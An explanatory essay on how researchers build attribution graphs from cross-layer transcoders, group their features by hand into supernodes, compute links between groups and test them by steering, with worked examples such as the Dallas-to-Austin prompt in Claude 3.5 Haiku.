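# Grouping attribution-graph features into supernodes, and what it shows about the right grain of explanation

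## What are attribution graphs and supernodes?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output. Most of its nodes are features, learned units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept or word. Its arrows show how much each feature raised or lowered others on the way from the prompt to the next word. A supernode is a set of these nodes that a researcher has merged under one label because they appear to do the same job. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model from October 2024.

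I'll use one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", as a running example. Haiku completes it with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The model might do something similar in a single pass through its layers, or it might have memorised the ending because the sentence appeared often in its training data. Both would produce "Austin", so we can only tell which happened by examining the model's internals.

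### From neurons to features

Haiku is a transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. A higher logit means a more probable token.

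Trying to explain a model by finding out what each neuron responds to and then tracing the connections mostly fails, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept across many of them. In *circuit-tracer*, a paper on open-source software for making attribution graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add that neurons are often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is really firing.

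Sparse dictionary learning gets around this with a small auxiliary network. The network takes in a list of activations $h$ from some place in the model and computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

where $\tilde{h}'$ is its attempt to reproduce a target list of activations $h'$. The middle list $z$ is much longer than $h$, often 32 times longer or more, and training pushes towards an accurate reconstruction in which almost all of $z$ is zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the full set of features is the dictionary. With so many entries available and so few of them on at once, a feature can afford to specialise.

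To learn what a feature represents, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look at which output tokens it promotes or suppresses. They then label the feature based on their interpretation of those examples, which can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels in one domain, two-digit addition, where they could plot a feature's activity over every possible sum. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had interpreted one feature as "any sum ending in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9."

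### Transcoders and the replacement model

The most common kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activations it is given. It describes a state of the model but not how the model got from one state to the next. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can replace the layer's neurons.

A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, the kind that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output there and at every later layer. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions of all features from the first layer to that one:

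$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$. This design shortens the chains in the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each boosting the next. The cross-layer version merged them all into features at layer 1. So some near-duplicates are merged before any researcher groups features by hand. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, and if the original model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

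Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model that can run on its own. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with an 18-layer research model and a dictionary of 10 million features. The replacement's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts, which excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict. That is impressive for a network built from interpretable parts, but a model that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining what the original did on any given prompt.

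The local replacement model is specific to one prompt. At every layer and position, it adds an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. It also uses the original model's attention patterns and normalisation divisors for that prompt, and treats both as constants. By construction, its output therefore exactly matches the original model's.

The local replacement model matches the original model's outputs and activations, but it may not share the original's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Researchers therefore use a graph of the local replacement model to form hypotheses about the original, then test them by changing feature activations in the original and observing the effects.

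### Nodes, edges and frozen attention

An attribution graph records the interactions inside the local replacement model for one prompt. It has four kinds of node:

- feature nodes, each standing for one feature active at one token position (a feature active at two positions gives two nodes);
- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- error nodes, which hold the gaps between the transcoder and the real MLPs;
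- output nodes, which stand for the candidate next tokens. The software of Hanna and colleagues takes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.

Edges start at feature, embedding and error nodes, and end at feature and output nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there.

The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

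$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of source activation. If a Dallas feature had activation 4 and its weight to a Texas feature were 0.5, the edge would be worth 2. The sum of all the edges into a feature is its pre-activation, the value it has before its activation threshold comes in.

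This sum works only if one feature's effect on another is linear, which it isn't in an ordinary transformer. An attention head (an attention layer contains several) first computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then copies over a transformed version of the information there, scaled by those weights. The copying is linear, but the weights aren't, because they depend on products of activations at two positions and on competition between all the available positions. Doubling one activation could shift the whole pattern. Once the researcher freezes the pattern at its values on this prompt, the head only multiplies by constants and adds. Freezing the normalisation divisors makes normalisation linear too, and the transcoder features have already replaced the MLPs' own nonlinearity. The remaining routes between two features are all linear, and $w_{s \to t}$ is their sum. Hanna and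 Ameisen (2026), who used the method on open models of up to 14 billion parameters, point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the direct effects computed this way are exact if one ignores any influence a feature has on the attention patterns.

Freezing attention can leave an important part of the computation unexplained. For example, Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another, which is the main thing to explain here. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to break attention scores down into pairs of features, but this required going back to sparse autoencoders and giving up the linear treatment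 of the MLPs. The Dallas graph comes from the original method, which freezes attention.

### Pruning the graph and scoring it

Around a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of which have little effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by estimating each node's influence on the output through every possible path.

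They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The result is a matrix, here called $P$, in which each entry is the share of a target's input that comes from a given source. Multiplying $P$ by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, doing so again gives the three-step paths, and the total over all lengths is

$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

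A node's influence is the sum of its entries in $B$ for the output nodes, each weighted by the probability of that output token. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. Because influence is computed from absolute values, a feature that pushed against "Austin" would count as much as one that pushed equally hard for it.

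These settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds are arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. For one short prompt about an acronym, an 80% node threshold left 55 nodes and a 95% threshold left 236. Pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

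The same team devised two scores for how much of the computation a graph captures. *Circuit Tracing* compares them across several dictionaries, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them briefly. Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more. Replacement is the fraction of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through features alone.

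The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If every node in a graph gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness is 0.8, but only about half of the influence traced back three steps ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$) has avoided an error node. For a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while the per-layer graph scored 0.78 and 0.37. The per-layer graph's longer chains of features probably explain much of the difference in replacement scores.

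*CLT-Forge* (2026), a more recent library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports higher scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because the models and prompts differ. Pruning lowers the scores because the nodes it removes count as errors. In the acronym example, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55. A high score on either measure shows that features carry most of the influence in the local replacement model, but it is not evidence that the original model uses the same mechanism.

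### From features to supernodes

Many nodes in the pruned graph for the Dallas prompt look alike. Lindsey and colleagues found four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". Another responds to "capitals", but also to later parts of questions about state capitals and to part of the Chinese word for a provincial capital. Yet another responds to phrases for "capital" in several languages. These features wouldn't always activate together in other text, but on this prompt they all seem to contribute the idea of a capital, so the researchers grouped them into a supernode labelled "capital".

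They formed other boxes in the same way, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The word "say" marks features that push the model towards producing a certain kind of token, regardless of the text they respond to. This grouping makes the graph readable. "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does take the two steps, and that a shortcut also contributes to the answer.

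Each of these boxes is a supernode, a labelled group of attribution-graph nodes that researchers treat as one unit when they draw the arrows and when they intervene on the model. Researchers group the nodes by hand. In the interface described on *circuit-tracer*'s PyPI page, the user holds down the G key, clicks on the nodes to be grouped, and types a label. Researchers may group nodes by shared meaning, shared effects on the output or shared connections, depending on the claim that the diagram has to support.

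Supernode diagrams are also heavily selected. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful ones capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to compute completeness or replacement scores for their final diagrams, because these often leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does calculate both scores, counting only the grouped features as explained.

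Still, most readers of this research see the diagrams, and the explanations that go with them discuss Texas and Austin but rarely mention any particular feature out of the 30 million. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a single feature usually captures only part of a working component of the model, and that a group captures more of it. If they are right, the Texas group as a whole, rather than any single feature in it, may cause the model to say "Austin". But groups could also be needed because the dictionary split one concept into more features than necessary. So does the practice of grouping show that the right causal level lies above the individual feature?

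The same authors call the grouping "inherently somewhat subjective", so two careful people might start from the same graph and reach different explanations. They also tried clustering algorithms, but found none that covered all the groupings they needed. Grouping by hand is slow and probably loses information. It is still unclear how much the explanation depends on who does the grouping, whether a computation can produce groups as good as a researcher's, and how anyone could tell if it had.

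## How do researchers group features by hand?

A researcher opens the pruned graph in an interactive viewer. Hovering over or clicking a node shows the text its feature responds to, the tokens it promotes and its links to other nodes. Clicking with a key held down pins the node to a separate, smaller graph, where the researcher groups the pinned nodes.

Pruning narrows down which nodes to pin, but it isn't entirely automatic. In their study of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues pruned the graphs a second time to make them easier to explore, and they tagged some nodes of interest so that this second round wouldn't remove them. So a researcher's judgement about which features matter can affect the graph before anyone groups features.

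### Working back from the output

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) note in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that people who trace circuits often search backwards from the output. In the Dallas graph, a researcher would start at the output node for "Austin" and follow its strongest incoming edges back to the features they come from. The researcher reads those features, pins the ones that seem to matter, looks at what feeds those, and repeats this until reaching the words of the prompt. Because a feature's incoming edges add together, the researcher can easily see how much each source contributes and ignore the weak ones.

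How a researcher interprets a feature depends on its layer. Many features in early layers respond to one word or a few closely related words, which is obvious from their top examples. Many features in late layers push the model towards particular words, so the list of tokens they promote is more useful. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, and to label them Ameisen and colleagues also looked at neighbouring features in the graph. They sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

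Imperfect labels still revealed a lot of structure, but the researchers say their interpretations are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature activates. Someone grouping features may therefore put two together only because they missed the difference between them. Even for addition problems, where the researchers could check their labels, they had struggled to use text examples alone to tell apart features for rough magnitudes at different scales. Nobody can run that check on the dozens of features related to refusing a request.

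Researchers alternate between grouping features and tracing how the groups connect. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues formed a few groups, looked at their connections in the viewer, and then labelled more features and formed more groups before drawing the full diagram. They chose all their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention on the model. This order prevents researchers from redrawing a group to make an experiment come out well, but they could still redraw one to make the arrows tidier, since the arrows are visible throughout.

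### What makes features belong together

Ameisen and colleagues don't have a single rule for deciding which features to merge. They give several kinds of similarity that can justify a group:

- The features activate in similar contexts, like the features for the word "capital".
- The features have similar embedding or logit effects, which roughly means that they relate in the same way to the input tokens or the output tokens. The "say Austin" features all promote the same output.
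- The features have similar edges, so they take input from the same nodes or pass it on to the same nodes.

Features can be similar in one way and different in another. The "capital" and "say a capital" features are both about capitals, so someone sorting by topic might group them together. But "capital" features respond to a word in the prompt, while "say a capital" features push the model towards a kind of answer. Merging them would remove the arrow between them, which shows a step in how the model gets from the question to "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues choose whichever similarity matters for their claim about the mechanism, and that choice is hard to automate with a clustering algorithm.

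Researchers also apply two general constraints. The features in a group should promote one another, and their effects on downstream nodes should have the same sign.

Mutual promotion suits cases like the chain of Copenhagen features, which acts like one signal getting stronger. If the members suppressed one another, amplifying the group would partly cancel itself out. Mutual promotion can only be a preference, not a requirement, because two features in the same layer have no edge between them.

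The constraint on signs prevents effects from cancelling out. If one feature adds 2 to the logit for "Austin" and another subtracts 1.5, the group would seem to contribute only 0.5, and suppressing both would barely change the answer, even though each has a large effect. Alongside the "say Austin" features, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that activates when "Austin" is the likely next word but makes the model less likely to say it. They suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence. Grouping by context alone would put this feature in "say Austin", where it would counteract the other members. *ADAG* (2026), which proposes an automatic method, reports that features with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output, and it separates them so that they don't dilute the effect of steering the group.

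### Grouping by the facet that matters

Ameisen and colleagues explain their approach using the acronym of a made-up organisation. They gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The model has to take the first letters of three words and put them in the right order to do this.

Three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, which could matter in other text, but here it only matters that the word starts with D. All three have positive edges to the same downstream nodes, so the researchers merged them. They did the same for the other words and for the features that build up the answer. In the resulting diagram, "Digital" promotes "say D_" (the underscore stands for any letter), and "say D_" and similar groups promote "say DAG". The groups vary a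 lot in size, with six features in "say D_" and only one in "say _A".

On a different prompt, the same three "Digital" features might have to stay separate. If the task were to copy a word with its original capitalisation, a feature for "DIGITAL" and a feature for "digital" would play different roles. A supernode therefore describes what features do on one prompt and may not apply to another.

The second example is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the same model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The diagram has two main paths, one from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and one from Michael Jordan to features about basketball. The group at the start of the basketball path mixes features sensitive to "Michael", an early feature for the pair of tokens "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features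 that respond to both Michael Jordan and unrelated things. One of the polysemantic features activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

Ameisen and colleagues include polysemantic features in a group as long as they share a facet that is relevant to the prompt. The "synergy" feature is in this group because Michael Jordan activates it on this prompt, though its top examples wouldn't suggest putting it there. In a milder case from the Dallas graph, one of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. Its Texas facet is relevant to finding the state capital, even though its law facet mostly isn't.

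I think this rule is reasonable but loose. Almost any feature that is active on "Jordan" and has a positive edge towards basketball could qualify, whatever else it responds to. Suppressing the whole Michael Jordan group has a large effect on the logit for "basketball", but a few members could be causing nearly all of it, so the experiment doesn't show that every member belongs in the group.

The group also hides some of the computation by putting several steps in one box. The model recognises "Michael" before it recognises "Michael Jordan", and Ameisen and colleagues say that a complex set of mechanisms seems to bring in the model's stored information about him. They suspect that their ordinary-language categories often hide detail in the same way, with broad labels such as "harmful request" covering features from different depths of the model that have specialised roles.

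### What the diagram leaves out

The researcher also has to decide which features to leave out of the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues call the routine parts of a graph "boring". On an addition problem, these include the features for maths in general and many others that make the model more likely to output some number. The model needs them to answer "36+59" with a number, but they don't explain why the answer is 95 rather than 94.

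Annotators can leave most of a graph's features ungrouped. Patel and colleagues examined 15 hand-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On average, the annotators had put 33.7 features into 6.6 groups, or about five features per group. At the pruning threshold Patel and colleagues used for this comparison, a graph had roughly 585 features, so the annotators had grouped around 6% of them. Some of the rest were probably routine, some were probably minor, and there may be some that nobody looked at. We can't tell from the averages how many there were of each.

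Ameisen and colleagues didn't score their simplified diagrams, because they deliberately left out the uninteresting parts. They also didn't measure the coherence of their groups, and left readers to check that the groupings are sensible. Readers can do this because the interactive graphs are public, but checking a group properly means reading its features one by one and also searching for missing features that belong in it. The search takes much longer than the reading.

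They suggest a more principled way to decide what is boring, by taking a family of similar prompts and setting aside any feature active on all of them. For addition problems, this would remove the "maths" features and keep the ones that depend on the particular numbers. But the result depends on the choice of family. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", and got the same diagram with Oakland, California and Sacramento in place of Dallas, Texas and Austin. If these two prompts were the family, any "capital" and "say a capital" features active on both would count as boring, even though they are part of the explanation. A family of questions about Texas would keep them but might remove the Texas features.

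### How long it takes and who does it

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation can take more time. These figures apply only to the minority of prompts on which the method works. Patel and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues when estimating that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, although a clear overall picture is not quite the same as a full annotation. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) gives a similar figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer.

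This is quick for a single case study, but the time adds up over many graphs. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that people had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of open models. At one to two hours each, annotating them all would take one person three and a half to seven years of full-time work. The report's contributors came from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Several of these groups had built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings, including the step through Texas, which they found in Gemma-2-2B. The report lists making the grouping systematic, or even automating it, as an open question.

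Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes users working as the Anthropic researchers did. They generate a graph, build a subgraph based on their hypotheses, and then steer individual nodes or whole supernodes. Starting from a hypothesis makes a large graph manageable, but it also makes it easy to pin the features that fit and leave out the ones that don't. So it helps to settle on the groups before steering, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

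Researchers have since grouped features by hand in models that take images as well as text. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had human experts find and annotate circuits in Gemma-3-4B. They chose this over partly automated methods because they consider a human-annotated circuit the most accurate and interpretable representation of a mechanism.

Images make the reading step harder. When a feature activates on a word, the researcher can see the word, but this model compresses each picture into 256 tokens, and the researcher can't tell much from a token's number about what the feature has picked up. Yang and colleagues therefore made a heat map for each token to estimate which regions of the picture it draws on, using attention patterns from the part of the model that processes images. They left the maps unsmoothed so the experts would see the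 raw information. The experts then grouped features with similar functions into shared nodes, much as others do for text.

Studies of planning also rely on researchers to interpret the features. Hanna and Ameisen traced up to 100 rhyming couplets in each Qwen3 model and analysed the circuits qualitatively. In one couplet, the lines end with "stayed" and "laid". Halfway through the second line, a set of features they describe as "near end of a line of poetry" becomes active and causes the model to attend back to the end of the first line. They found an interpretable circuit of this kind only in the larger models.

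Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku, when writing poetry, picks out candidate rhymes at the line break, before it starts the second line. *Planning or Improvisation* (2026) re-tested this result with open models and open cross-layer transcoders, and found no such plan at the line break. Its results were also very sensitive to which features the experimenter used. In one setting, swapping one injected feature for another changed the size of the effect from 3.5× to 33,860×.

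## How are the links between groups computed and tested?

Two groups can have dozens of feature edges between them, which a supernode diagram replaces with a single arrow. Ameisen and colleagues compute the arrow's strength from those edges. They then test the diagram by changing the activations of a whole group in the original model and measuring the effect on the other groups and the output.

### From feature edges to group links

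The strength of the link from a source group $S$ to a target group $T$ is

$$L_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

Here $A'_{t,s}$ is the share of target feature $t$'s input that comes from source feature $s$, and the weight $f_t$ (frac_external in the original formula) is the share that comes from outside $t$'s own group. These definitions are inferred from the symbols' names and from the pruning algorithm, which also takes absolute edge weights and rescales each node's inputs to sum to 1.

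For each target feature, the formula adds up the shares that come from the source group. It then averages these totals over the target group, giving more weight to features that get more of their input from outside that group.

Suppose the "Texas" group has just two features, $t_1$ and $t_2$, with these made-up inputs:

| Target feature | From "Dallas" | From $t_1$ | From elsewhere | Weight $f_t$ |
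|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 0.6 | none | 0.4 | 1 |
| $t_2$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The link from "Dallas" to "Texas" is then

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.5} = \frac{0.7}{1.5} \approx 0.47$$

A plain average of 0.6 and 0.2 would be 0.40. The weighted figure is higher because $t_2$ gets half its input from $t_1$, so its other inputs are weaker evidence of where the group's activity comes from.

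The weighting matters more when a group contains a chain of features that amplify one signal. For example, one feature might take 0.6 of its input from "Dallas", while four more each take 0.9 from the previous feature in the chain and 0.1 from somewhere unrelated. The plain average is 0.12, which makes Dallas look almost irrelevant. The weighted link is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43.

The correction is only partial. In the two-feature example, the formula gives 0.37 for the link from everything outside both groups, so the two incoming links add up to 0.83 rather than 1. The missing 0.17 comes from $t_1$'s input to $t_2$, which still counts towards $t_2$'s total. If we ignored input from inside the group altogether, "Dallas" would supply 0.8 of the 1.5 units from outside, or 0.53. Any of these calculations could be a reasonable way to define link strength.

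The strength of a link also depends on which features are in each group. The formula sums over source features and averages over target features. As long as the shares are never negative, enlarging the source group can strengthen its outgoing links but not weaken them, while enlarging the target group can weaken the link. For example, adding a third Texas feature that gets nothing from "Dallas" or from the other two would reduce the link from 0.47 to 0.28. The formula also doesn't include how active a target feature is or how much it affects the answer, so a minor feature can change the link as much as an important one.

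### What merging can destroy

If the shares are computed from absolute values, the link doesn't show whether the source group raises or lowers the target. Two source features that each supply 0.3 of a target's input give a link of 0.6, even if one promotes the target and the other suppresses it. With signed values, the two would cancel and the link would be zero.

Grouping only features whose effects have the same sign reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that one feature often influences another by several paths, which can differ in length and sign. Two features with positive edges to the same node might therefore have opposite effects further on. The diagram for the Michael Jordan prompt includes negative links from the basketball features to the logit for "football". Averaging unsigned shares would lose those signs, so the researchers would have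 to get them from the feature edges.

Merging also removes information about layers and token positions. In the Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues annotated for Gemma-2-2B, the "Texas" group has six features, all active on the word "Dallas" but spread over layers 4 to 20. An arrow into or out of this group could connect anywhere in that range. When a group mixes token positions, the diagram hides the step in which attention carries information from one word to another.

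Merging features can even make the diagram show a path that doesn't exist. Suppose "Dallas" promotes one Texas feature that affects nothing else, and a second Texas feature gets its input from another part of the prompt and promotes "say Austin". Merging the two into one "Texas" group would give the diagram an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" to "say Austin". A reader would see two-step reasoning, but no signal passes from the first step to the second.

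Merging can also introduce loops. Hanna and Ameisen define feature circuits as acyclic, which means that no path leads back to where it started. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never back to an earlier token, so the original features cannot form a loop. But if a path runs from feature $a_1$ to $b_1$ to $a_2$, merging $a_1$ and $a_2$ into group $A$ creates an arrow from $A$ to $b_1$ and another from $b_1$ back to $A$. The Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other in the per-layer graph would produce a loop like this if each set became one group.

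In a single pass the signal only moves forward, so the loop doesn't mean that the model repeats a step. Loops also distort the influence calculation used for pruning, which adds up paths of every length. If each of the two edges supplies half of its target's input, the merged links are 0.5 from $A$ to $b_1$ and 0.25 back to $A$, since $a_1$ gets nothing from $b_1$. The total from $A$ to $b_1$ should be 0.5, but the calculation adds $0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 \approx 0.06$ for one trip around the loop and a smaller amount for each further trip. Researchers can avoid this by splitting $A$ into an early and a late group, or by computing influence on the features before merging them.

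Ameisen and colleagues themselves call supernodes a "not-very-principled abstraction". A diagram can be useful despite these losses, but its arrows need to be tested on the model. Whether a group with such different members can count as a single cause is a separate question, which has formal answers.

### Steering a whole group

To test a group, researchers multiply the activation of every member by the same factor and then run the original model. A factor of 0 turns the group off, 2 doubles it, and −1 reverses it. On the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by −1, added up the activations in each of the other groups, and plotted each total as a fraction of its original value.

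If the factor is $M$, the direct change in a target feature's input is

$$\Delta h_t = (M - 1) \sum_{s \in S} A_{s \to t}$$

where $A_{s \to t}$ is the ordinary signed edge weight. If the group's edges into a target add up to 2, turning the group off lowers the target's input by 2, a factor of −1 lowers it by 4, and a factor of −5 lowers it by 12. So a factor of −1 does more than remove the group. It pushes the target down by as much as the group used to push it up.

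The link strength from the adjacency formula doesn't predict the size of this change. For example, if the two Texas features have activations of 2 and 8 and all their inputs are positive, turning off "Dallas" directly removes 60% of $t_1$ and 20% of $t_2$, so the group's total falls by 28%. If the fall in $t_1$ also reaches $t_2$, then $t_2$ loses half its activation, and the total falls by 52%. The link strength is 0.47 in both cases. Researchers can use the diagram to predict which groups should fall, but they need the feature edges and activations to predict by how much.

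The experiment is harder to set up with a cross-layer transcoder, because each feature writes to several layers. Subtracting the feature's contribution at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. If the output of layer 2 helps to cause the output of layer 3 in the original model, changing layer 2 already changes layer 3, and subtracting the feature's contribution to layer 3 as well would remove too much.

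Ameisen and colleagues get around this with constrained patching:

1. They run the model normally on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. For a chosen range of layers, they work out what the MLP outputs would be if the group's features had their new activations and everything else stayed the same.
3. They fix the MLP outputs in that range at these values and let the later layers respond, while keeping the attention patterns as they were.

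No MLP output in the range can change in response to the intervention, which prevents double counting but also blocks some real effects. If the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the intervention changes a feature in layer 3, the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 will partly or completely overwrite the consequences of that change. If the range covered every layer, all the MLP outputs would be fixed in advance, and the experiment couldn't test how the model responds.

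An alternative called iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range as the change spreads. This captures the effects that constrained patching blocks, at least according to the replacement model. However, it repeatedly converts activations into features and back, and the errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching because it checks particular links more precisely. Hanna and colleagues' software uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option, so two people using different settings could steer the same group by the same factor and get different results.

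### Which effects test the graph

If a researcher suppresses group A and the diagram has an arrow from A to B, B's activity will almost certainly fall. This drop mostly follows from how the edges are defined, so it does little to confirm the graph. An edge is a linear effect computed with attention frozen, and suppressing A changes its output by a known amount, also with attention frozen. Ameisen and colleagues say that the direct effect is guaranteed when the range of layers used for the intervention ends at the layer where B reads its input.

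Effects beyond the first link are the real test of the graph. Suppose the graph shows A promoting B, B promoting C, and C promoting a word. Suppressing A will lower B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, but C and the word will fall only if the original model responds to the change in B as the graph predicts. The same test can expose the false path through "Texas" described above. If "Dallas" affects one Texas feature and a different one promotes "say Austin", suppressing "Dallas" will lower the total for "Texas" but shouldn't affect "say Austin" by that route.

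These later effects matched the acronym diagram. Suppressing the features for each word lowered the activation of the matching first-letter groups, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered the activation of the "say DA_" group, which depends on both letters.

The addition prompt "36+59" is a more demanding test, because its diagram has separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the answer. In Haiku, suppressing the last-digit features of either number lowered the whole last-digit path, including features that combine a 6 with a 9 and features for sums ending in 5. The rough-size path stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features produced the opposite pattern. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate, because an intervention that disrupted the model in general would probably have damaged both.

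The actual answers are harder to explain. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in "36", Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in "59" should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. The experiment supports the broad division into two paths but not a precise account of how the model combines them.

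The absence of an arrow between two groups is also a prediction that can be tested. On the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" and a much smaller effect on the other group. This fits a diagram with two parallel paths. If one group had fed strongly into the other through features missing from the diagram, suppressing the first should have lowered the second group's activity as well.

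These experiments all freeze attention, as the graph does, so they cannot reveal errors caused by freezing it. For example, if changing the "Dallas" features would make the model attend to a different word, neither the graph nor the experiments would show it.

### Choosing the factor and the layers

Researchers have to choose how hard to steer, and there is no standard factor. Suppressing "say _A" by a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the logit for "DAG", but a factor of −5 had a visible effect. The effect at −1 was minor partly because, compared with the six features in "say D_", "say _A" has only one. It also affects the answer only indirectly, through "say DA_".

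The effect of group size follows from the formula for the direct change. Suppose six features each have an edge of 1 to the same target. Steering them by a factor of −1 lowers the target's input by 12. A single feature with the same edge would need a factor of −11 to lower it as much. So a large group may have a bigger effect than a small one at the same factor only because the researcher put more features in it. A fair comparison would require steering the groups by different factors, or comparing each with other groups of the same size.

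Hanna and colleagues used stronger factors on a version of the Dallas prompt. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their values on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. In another experiment, they steered a group of Spanish features by −2 throughout a continuation, and the model switched to English.

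Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of factors as somewhat ad hoc. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output meaningfully, and features that weren't active on a prompt often need activations well above their usual level. They suspect this is because their interventions capture the mechanism incompletely. For example, a group may be missing some members, which would continue to support the original answer. But a large factor takes the model far from its normal activations, so a dramatic change in the output is weaker evidence about what the group normally does.

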